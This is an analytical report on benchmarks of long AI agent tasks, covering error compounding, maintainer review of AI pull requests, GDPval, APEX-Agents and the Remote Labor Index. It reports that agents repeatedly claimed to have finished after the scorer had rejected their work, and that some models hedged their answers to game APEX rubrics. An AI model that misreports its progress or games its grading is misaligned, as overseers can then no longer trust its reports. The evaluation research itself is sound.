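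Because the sample contains only failures, this is not good evidence that *c*, the share of errors repaired, is close to zero. The sample leaves out any agent that repaired its error and finished the job. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that arises because the cases studied differ from those left out. The records do contain some successful repairs of other errors along the way. The early origin of the errors fits the idea that plans are riskier than later steps, but an error will also look early if the run loops for an hour after it.

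Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely human annotators would agree with it. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had human labels for the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of the label. The runs were also fairly short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and nine in the other.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested much longer runs. It gave fifteen models up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. A program scored the work from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes and counted a task as solved at a score of 0.95. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 48.1% of the tasks, while 16.8% of runs succeeded across all models.

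In many failed runs, agents had finished a lot of the work. On 30 tasks that involved reproducing the behavior of an existing scientific or engineering program, agents averaged 0.221 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. Long runs also kept improving, with 42% of solutions arriving after the first hour and 21% after the second. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended clearly below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position. Agents therefore fail more often by leaving work unfinished than by ruining what they have built, which fits badly with a model in which the first error makes the whole task fail.

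The agents are poor judges of whether they have finished. GPT-6 Astra typically first reported completion after seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved, it reported completion 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of completion reports came from runs that never passed. That figure overstates how often an early report is wrong, because the benchmark sends the agent back to work after each false report, so a single run that never passes can add dozens. Still, the agents kept reporting success after the scoring program had rejected their work.

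### Rival explanations

The first possible explanation is that an agent's own mistakes make it more likely to err again. A language model chooses each step partly by continuing the text so far, so it may make more errors when that text already contains many. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that isolates this effect. While the model kept a running tally, the researchers changed how many errors its earlier answers contained, holding the length and format fixed. At the same point in the task, the model was more accurate when its earlier answers contained fewer errors. This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, although the task is artificial and can't show how large the effect is in real projects. ChainSWE suggests a related problem in which the damage is in the code itself, so clearing the agent's transcript would not remove it.

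Performance may also fall because the agent loses information. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, separates three things that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether a system keeps information between steps or sessions. An agent that can attend to a very long text may still start each session with no memory of the last. When the text no longer fits, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier record with a summary. A summary of a month's editing might omit the director's remark that one character must never appear in daylight.

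Some evidence suggests that compaction hurts performance. In SWE-Marathon, a set of project-sized programming tasks that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of those without it. But only long runs need compaction, and many of those may already have been failing. METR also got worse results from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simple compacting scaffold than with its usual scaffold, though it had spent much less time refining the new one and could not use exactly the same tasks.

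The explanation that agents check their own work poorly has broader support. Wang and colleagues found that agents left evidence unused, and agents in Li and colleagues' benchmark falsely reported that they had finished. Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. If poor checking is the problem, a separate checker should help, and a critic agent did improve results on the freelance projects discussed later. Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent reviewer who read the neglected evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, but they did not rerun the agents with one. Restoring an earlier saved state looked less promising. It would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

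Agents may also have had little practice at long work. Short tasks are cheaper to build, and the same amount of computing allows more attempts at them. Rewards are also less informative on long tasks. If an agent works for six hours and receives a single "fail", that result gives little indication of which of several hundred actions was at fault. Chen and colleagues describe a shift towards rewarding intermediate steps for this reason. None of this directly tests whether lack of practice explains the fall in performance. A direct test would compare otherwise identical models trained on short and long work. This explanation is also compatible with the others, since a model that rarely had to repair its own hour-old mistakes in training would have had little chance to learn how.

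Some of the decline may not be caused by task length. Of the 24 tasks that no model solved in Li and colleagues' benchmark, half involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis. On eight of those, no model scored above 0.2 even with partial credit. Li and colleagues attribute these failures to the demands of sustained debugging, but the individual faults may just be hard to find. Testing each repair separately from a clean start would help show which explanation is right.

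Long runs also give the surrounding software more chances to break. Wang and colleagues searched all 184 runs in one of their source collections and found that a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of one system's 58 runs. In 25 of them, the scaffold then submitted an answer that no agent had written. The collection's human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of those failures, most often the one that browsed the web.

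## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers would not merge

Software is easier to check automatically than most work, and programs produced nearly all the scores in the last two sections. Open-source projects also have maintainers, who judge each change as a whole and decide what goes into the shared code. A contributor submits a change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it. Researchers can therefore score the same change in two ways, by running tests on it and by asking a maintainer whether to merge it. Many of these changes are only a few lines long, so the length of the work need not be the reason the two scores differ.

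### How SWE-bench scores a change

SWE-bench takes its tasks from issues in open-source projects, which are written reports of bugs or missing features. A human developer later resolved each issue with a pull request. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues that people screened to remove those with vague instructions or unfair tests.

As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. It writes a change, and a program runs two groups of tests on the result. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed because of the bug and should pass once the issue is resolved. The "pass-to-pass" tests worked before and should still work. The agent doesn't see the new tests that came with the human fix. The issue counts as resolved if every test passes, and otherwise the agent scores zero.

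Suppose a plotting function crashes on an empty list. A fail-to-pass test would check that it now handles an empty list, and the pass-to-pass tests would check that it still plots other lists correctly. An agent that copied forty lines from another file to avoid the crash would get the same score as one that wrote a two-line fix.

Maintainers care how a fix is written because someone has to look after the code for years. They also check that the contributor has written tests to catch the bug if it returns, updated the documentation, followed the project's style and used existing functions. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark built around such requirements, describes a real case in which a contributor's first version did what the issue asked but changed a public interface in a way that would have broken other people's programs. The reviewer recommended adding a new parameter instead.

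Running more of a project's existing tests would catch only a few of these problems. According to *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix modified, and one study found that 7.2 to 8.4% of the changes SWE-bench accepted failed the developers' full test suite. Models may also score higher because they saw the tasks or their solutions in training. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated in this way.

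### METR's first comparison

In August 2025 METR compared automatic and holistic scoring on 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The issues came from its trial of experienced developers, who had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each one, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues, and its changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

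The researchers then read one change for each of 15 issues and looked for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Share of 11 changes that failed the tests | Share of 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
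| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the stdlib-js issues asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's version worked as well as the human one, but it was longer, repeated checks unnecessarily, and ignored a function in the project that already did part of the job. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

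The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, about a third of the time people had taken to do such work from scratch. Even a change that nobody could merge might therefore have saved a developer some time. These estimates are rough because the researchers had not written the original code and made the estimates by comparing each change with the human solution.

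Four changes is also a very small sample. If half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. Both projects have unusually high standards for tests and documentation, which a small company's internal tool might not need.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

METR (2026) followed this in March with a larger study in which four actual maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects. The changes covered 95 SWE-bench Verified issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis counts every change that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, the maintainers read 31 changes that had failed and found that the tests had rejected good work on only one of 27 issues.

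Maintainers can be inconsistent, and they reject people's work too. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years earlier, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes. METR treats that figure as the best achievable result and divides the AI acceptance rates by it, so a model whose changes maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

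The tests' pass rate exceeded the maintainers' acceptance rate by an average of 34.9 percentage points before this adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Those gaps imply that the models' changes passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged them on about 23%. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human changes. Dividing 40% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 58%, so about four in ten of the AI changes that passed were unacceptable for reasons other than ordinary disagreement. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

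The 68% figure is based on only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. If the true figure were 55%, the adjusted acceptance rate would be about 72%, and if it were 81%, the rate would be about 49%. There is a gap at both ends of this range, but its size is uncertain. The gap also differs between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap may be due to that reviewer being strict.

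The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't resolve the issue, so the tests had missed real bugs as well as poor code quality. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its fix didn't work. Claude Opus 4 replaced many test failures with changes whose only fault was poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

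To check whether maintainers were rejecting changes over small problems, METR also counted every change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models still scored about half as well by this standard as they did on the tests.

The study favored the models in that maintainers ignored missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the four passing changes of the earlier study. But the models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the projects' usual automatic tools were not running and a maintainer might have recognized a human fix from years ago or guessed that an AI had written a change. Reviewers treat work differently when they know an AI wrote it. Roy (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change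 than a human one.

The study also converted the scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of lengths, but the researchers consider the large difference well supported. They are much less sure that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best of their time.

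### What revision might change

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each and received no comments, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. The human changes in the study were final versions, so the comparison was unequal. Many of the faults, such as a missing page of documentation, also look easy to fix once someone has pointed them out. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished change, including review and revision. Apparently nobody has yet published such a study.

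*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that working projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests it studied. These were refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. That rate is higher than the 68% for human changes in the maintainer study, but the two figures measure different things, because developers chose which of the agents' changes to submit and may have corrected them before or after review. Reviewers also accepted many changes that added new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags questionable code, though these changes often removed old warnings too.

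But revisions take up the reviewer's time. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database engine whose backlog reached 500 open pull requests in October 2026. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, complains that he often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes. He could have the same exchange with an AI himself, so he gains nothing from the person in between. Reviewers may also want something that revising the code can't provide. In Roy (2026), *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, practitioners said their willingness to review an AI-written change depended partly on whether someone would take responsibility for it after the merge.

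### Newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and there seems to be no repeat of the maintainer study with models from 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria for judging them. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for quality.

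Several of the checks automate a maintainer's habits. One runs the agent's tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change. A second AI model compares the readability and design of the change with the maintainer's written standards.

In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the right text, but if a maintainer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The change failed a mandatory requirement, so it scored zero.

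Scores have risen quickly. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in June 2026. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1, which is not strictly comparable with the first version. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and more blockers, they scored 45.5% and 42.8%. These scores differ from the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the benchmark has a separate pass rate, which must be at least as high as the score because a failed change gets zero and a passing one gets at most full marks.

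Harder tasks alone can produce a gap as large as the one between these scores and those on ordinary benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1. But the same model gets only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, which doesn't require code to meet a maintainer's standard. Cognition's own SWE-2 scores lower on Terminal-Bench 4 (27.3%) than on FrontierCode (50.0%). To isolate the effect of stricter judging, researchers have to score the same changes by both tests and maintainers' standards, as the two METR studies did. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check its grading.

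*SWE-Gate* comes closer to that design. It uses one set of tests to check whether a repair works and another to check whether it meets a reviewer's requirements, and it found that many repairs passed the first set but failed the second. Tests can evidently check some of what maintainers want, provided someone has written the requirement down.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compared changes that pass SWE-bench's tests with the human fixes, and found that newer models' changes more often behave differently from the human fixes. Such a difference isn't always a fault. In one of the stdlib-js issues from 2025, the agent's function returned a list where the human's returned nothing, and neither the instructions nor the tests had specified the return value, though a contributor who was unsure could have asked.

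Maintainers report that AI contributions have improved but that problems remain. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, still sees a lot of "correct" code that solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Much of the code Lamb receives probably came from a short prompt with little human checking, so it may not show what a well-instructed agent could do.

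The standard for merging may be changing. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes projects in which teams of agents write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge. If maintainers also come to rely on agents to maintain the code, they may care less about how easily people can read it. A new study could then find a higher acceptance rate even if the code had not improved.

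## Office deliverables judged by professionals: GDPval and APEX-Agents

A sales forecast or a legal memo has no test suite, so someone usually has to read it to judge it. Three recent benchmarks of office work handle this in different ways. GDPval pays professionals to compare AI work with human work. APEX-Agents uses an AI model to check the work for a few facts. Agents' Last Exam includes only work that a program can check against a stored reference or fixed criteria.

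### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), in September 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o labelled each occupation's official tasks as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, including film and video editors, producers and directors, according to a later presentation of *GDPval*.

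Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience in these jobs wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. They based each task on real work, writing a request, usually with reference files, and supplying a finished deliverable such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. An average of five reviewers checked each task. The results below come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, based on times that the task writers reported and reviewers checked. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

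To grade a deliverable, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks the AI's version against the human's without knowing which is which. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's version or rate the two equal. Ties count in the AI's favor, so a rate of 50% is slightly below parity. If 14% of comparisons were ties, two equally good professionals would each have a win-or-tie rate of 57%.

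### One task from brief to grade

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* shows one of the public tasks in full. In it, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan that a venue's crew uses to set out microphones, amplifiers and monitors (the speakers or earpieces through which musicians hear themselves).

A real manager might just write "please send the venues a stage plot". The brief runs to several paragraphs, and much of it is information that a technician would already have or would go and find:

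| Stated in the brief | How a technician would normally know |
|---|---|
| The singers use earpieces but also like floor speakers | From rehearsals |
| The drummer's speaker goes at the ten o'clock position | From earlier shows |
| The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each needs its own connection box | From the set list, or by asking |
| The page is landscape, with the front of the stage at the bottom | From earlier stage plots |
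| The plan can leave out the drum microphones | From dealing with venues |

The agent still has to place the band correctly. "Stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, so it is on the left of this page, and an agent that missed this would draw the band in mirror image. The agent also has to number the outputs, draw legible icons and fit everything on one page. The brief has a small gap that a technician would probably ask about. The guitarist wants to hear the guitar through a floor speaker, but the brief lists no microphone or connection for the guitar and excludes additional instrument microphones.

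In the original study, each model attempted a task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gave nine comparisons with the human's plan. If the AI's plans won four of these, tied two and lost three, its win-or-tie rate on this task would be six in nine, or 67%. A split like this is not unusual, because one expert might prefer a clearer drawing and another more accurate numbering.

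### From 48% to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the first results, 47.6%. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

There seems to be no newer published comparison with human work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports ratings from GDPval-AA, a version in which AI judges compare the models' deliverables with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, which under the usual formula for such ratings means winning about 81% of their direct comparisons. Newer models would therefore probably score above 84.9% against human work, but we can't calculate their score from these ratings.

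AI judges also differ from human ones. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5 and scored its agreement with experts, counting a win against a tie as half agreement. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Tossing a coin between "win" and "loss" would give 50% on this measure, so the grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'. The grader agreed least with experts on the stronger OpenAI models, perhaps because AI models tend to favor their own output. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judge models instead of one.

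Human graders have their own biases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 14% on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint slides, and suggests that appearance may have swayed the graders. Some of that gap may instead reflect occupation, since different occupations produce different kinds of file. But appearance clearly matters. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files and fix errors, especially in layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client would care about layout too, so this is a problem only if graders missed errors in the content.

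A small part of the rise may come from tasks that have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are written as if a past date were the present. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model with web access can now look up.

The win-or-tie rate also counts every loss the same. Other experts re-examined a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and preferred its version in 23% of cases. They rated about half of its deliverables usable but weaker than the human's, and roughly 29% bad or worse, including about 3% catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis.

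A manager who doesn't know in advance which deliverables are bad has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving with a simple formula. The expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and redoes the job if it isn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time a person needs to do the job unaided. For GPT-5, *M* was under five minutes, *R* was 109 minutes, *w* was 39% and *H* was 404 minutes. The expected total is about 360 minutes, so a model that worked 90 times faster than a person would make the person only 1.12 times faster. If *w* were 85%, the person would be 2.3 times faster. Even a perfect model would make the person only 3.6 times faster, because review would take up nearly all the time. The formula underestimates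 the benefit by assuming that experts start again from scratch after every inadequate result, and overestimates it by ignoring the damage from catastrophic errors that they miss.

### What happened with shorter briefs

Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. Patwardhan and colleagues still list precise specification as a limitation of the benchmark, because people at work often first have to work out what the job is.

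GDPval also tested GPT-5 on prompts cut to 42% of their original length on average. These left out details such as where in the files to find certain data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded the output as before. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of missing specifications, because the jobs stayed the same and only the instructions changed. However, it covers only one model from 2025, and the researchers report no test of professionals working from the same short prompts. Some professionals would also have chosen the wrong format. Much of the missing information could also be found by searching, such as a number in a file. But searching won't reveal how a director wants a film to feel if the director has never said.

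Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, as in METR's data.

### APEX-Agents: finding the facts in a messy office

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI, released APEX-Agents in January 2026. To build it, teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers each acted out a client project for five to ten days (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). They took roles such as partner and analyst, sent each other emails and produced real documents. The projects produced 33 simulated offices with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote 480 tasks for an agent to do with those files, and estimated that a professional would need 1.8 hours for each. When other experts did 96 of the tasks, they took 1.4 hours on average.

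One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, its share price divided by its earnings per share. An analyst could choose among several versions of each number. The brief specifies the price implied by a valuation model and the diluted earnings in accounts of a certain date, but the agent still has to find them.

For each APEX-Agents task, experts wrote a rubric of true-or-false statements about the answer, four on average. An AI model checks the statements, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The model's verdicts matched human labels on 98.5% of 747 checks. That is well above the 66% for GDPval's automatic grader, but the judgment is much easier, since people disagree far less often about whether an answer contains the right ratio than about which of two reports is better. The drawback is that the rubric covers only essential content, so an answer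 can pass even if a client would find it hard to read. Only 58 of the tasks require a file, and the rest require a written message.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score at launch, passing 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt but only 13.4% on all eight attempts. The low scores were partly by design, since the experts could try their tasks on leading models and make the tasks harder. The top score rose to 30% in February, and Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 in the summer.

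In July Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by hedging, which Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The rubric checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could pass by giving one valuation using the mean and another using the median. A banker who did this would leave the client to choose between them. Version 1.1, released in September, gives hedged answers a zero. It also has only 240 tasks, all of which Mercor's experts re-examined to make sure each has a single correct answer.

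Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version with 68.6%. By the end of September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, and by late October Mercor's *APEX newsletter* had Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The earlier 24% and the latest 82% come from different versions of the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on the original version and 65.8% on version 1.1, so the revision alone may account for about 22 points of the increase. Different settings may also affect the scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) says its APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, which use maximum reasoning effort and newer tools.

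The best models still do better in some jobs than in others. In November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed top scores of 95.3% in consulting, 86.9% in banking and 76.7% in law.

Version 1.1 also tests something close to the shorter GDPval briefs. Mercor put many of the client's or firm's preferences in emails and old documents instead of the prompt, and told the models that such information might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only in about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate was 29.7 points higher. For some models, then, much of the trouble with incomplete instructions was that they didn't look for the missing information. That should be easier to fix than an inability to use what they find. But Mercor made sure the information was always in the files, and an agent in a real office may have to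 ask a person.

### Agents' Last Exam: professional work without human judges

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Agents' Last Exam in June to provide longer and more varied professional tasks that needed no human judge. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, along with the input files, the software to use and a way to score the result. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including animation, architecture and brain imaging. A program scores the agent's output against reference files or criteria that the agent can't see.

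This requirement excludes tasks that have no objective target, such as "Design an RPG game with monsters", which the submission rules give as an unsuitable example. The rules suggest having the agent reproduce an existing game instead, so that a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The agent still has to do long, interdependent work, but it no longer has to decide what makes a good game. The rules do accept a video task that involves moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, which takes tracking, cutting out and color matching.

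The published tasks also include a video storyboard, a shot-by-shot plan for a film. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the grading covers continuity, coverage and how closely the plan follows a reference shot list. A storyboard that departed from the list to tell the story better might lose points.

In June the best system passed 24.0% of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. On the hardest tier, Sun and colleagues found an average below 1% across systems. By November Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the 122 tasks in version 1.1, and its average score with partial credit was 77.4%.

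Average scores and completion rates are easy to confuse. OpenAI's July announcement put Claude Fable 5 at 40.5% on Agents' Last Exam. That was its average score, and it completed only 22.0% of the tasks. The average, which includes partial credit, is informative if a person will finish the job, but a client who expects a complete deliverable needs the completion rate.

### Why a high score would not automate the job

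Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review covered GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a set of complete freelance projects on which the best score was then 4%. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. The tasks require a wide range of professional skills and take people hours or days, and the published examples look reasonable. They compare the three benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers only a small part of a job, though coding agents have still changed how programmers work.

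Brand and Burnham argue against treating the scores as a measure of whole jobs, mostly because of the context surrounding each task. An employee has to keep a company's policies and strategy in mind and handle several pieces of work at once. GDPval supplies only the files needed for the task, so the agent doesn't have to work out which ones are relevant. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files and unfinished projects, though Brand and Burnham can't say how closely this resembles a real office.

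APEX-Agents takes its tasks from the core activities of bankers, consultants and lawyers. The 227 who answered Mercor's survey spent 47% of their time on these activities, and the rest on meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. An AI system might also be able to do much of the work these benchmarks leave out, but neither score measures that.

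Sun and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that an agent that passed their exam would be ready for sustained work in the profession. This would follow if a job consisted only of producing deliverables, but someone also has to decide which deliverable the client needs and notice when the request is wrong. In a benchmark, the builder does both before the agent starts. The cautious view therefore seems better supported, particularly since GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened its instructions.

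Brand and Burnham called for benchmarks with more complete work in a messier setting. One newer attempt, AA-Briefcase, simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. But agents do each task in a separate run without their own earlier work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Tasks in later weeks may instead come with standard earlier results that are the same for every model. The test therefore can't measure the kind of loss that ChainSWE found when agents inherited their own earlier changes.

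## Complete freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether an AI agent can complete a freelance order by itself. Such an order often includes several connected files, such as a set of short animations and the 3D models behind them, and the client pays for the whole set. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed the RLI with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and the best model did so on 41.3% in November 2026.

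### Buying finished work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They hired 358 freelancers, who had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site, and paid them about $41 for each sample of past work. This gave them 550 projects. After discarding the unsuitable ones and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. The most common categories include video, computer-aided design, graphic design, games, audio and architecture.

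Each project consists of a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable, which in most cases a client had already paid for. The professionals reported their hours and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large jobs, the longest of which took 450 hours, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The average time is close to the average for 275 jobs by randomly sampled Upwork freelancers, and about four times GDPval's average of seven hours.

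One brief asks for five "short, engaging animations" to market a new design of earbuds. The animations must show the silicone tips, the replaceable battery in the stem and the charging case, and the client also wants the 3D models. The input files are a few pictures. The brief doesn't specify the clips' length, camera movements or background, so the agent has to choose them, and a marketing department would judge the result partly by those choices.

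The agent's instructions forbid questions, so it can't ask about details the brief leaves out. The researchers also excluded work that depends on talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring or project management, and checked that each brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the job. The RLI still leaves some details unspecified, but an agent can't show the client a draft to settle them.

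The researchers also left out physical work, such as photography; work that takes months to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking; and products that a web browser can't display, such as mobile apps. They dropped most legal work for privacy reasons. They excluded most writing because AI could already do much of it, which would have made the projects uninformative.

Some of these choices make the test easier than freelancing, and others make it harder. Agents don't have to deal with clients, which is a large part of the job, but they also get no credit for the articles and advertising copy they could write. Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's list of job categories to compare the RLI with the market, and they note that software makes up a larger share of Upwork's jobs than of that list. An RLI score of 41.3% therefore isn't an estimate of the share of freelance jobs that AI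 could take over.

### What a reasonable client would accept

The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed rubric, as APEX-Agents does. They found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. A logo might have the right name, colors and file format but look as if a child had drawn it. So they replaced the rubrics with a judgement of the deliverable as a whole.

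A judge reads the brief, looks through the input files and the professional's deliverable, and then examines the agent's version. The judge chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's version is worse than the professional's, to the point that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

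Three judges rate each deliverable, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. Judges accept small faults in the agent's version, such as a minor omission, if the professional's version has similar ones. They took 11 minutes on average and could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable.

Unlike GDPval's graders, these judges know which version is the professional's, and their training covers typical AI mistakes, which may make them stricter with the agent. The researchers also didn't have a second freelancer do each project, so nobody knows what score an ordinary competent professional would get. In METR's study, maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes they reviewed, and a second freelancer would probably score below 100% here too.

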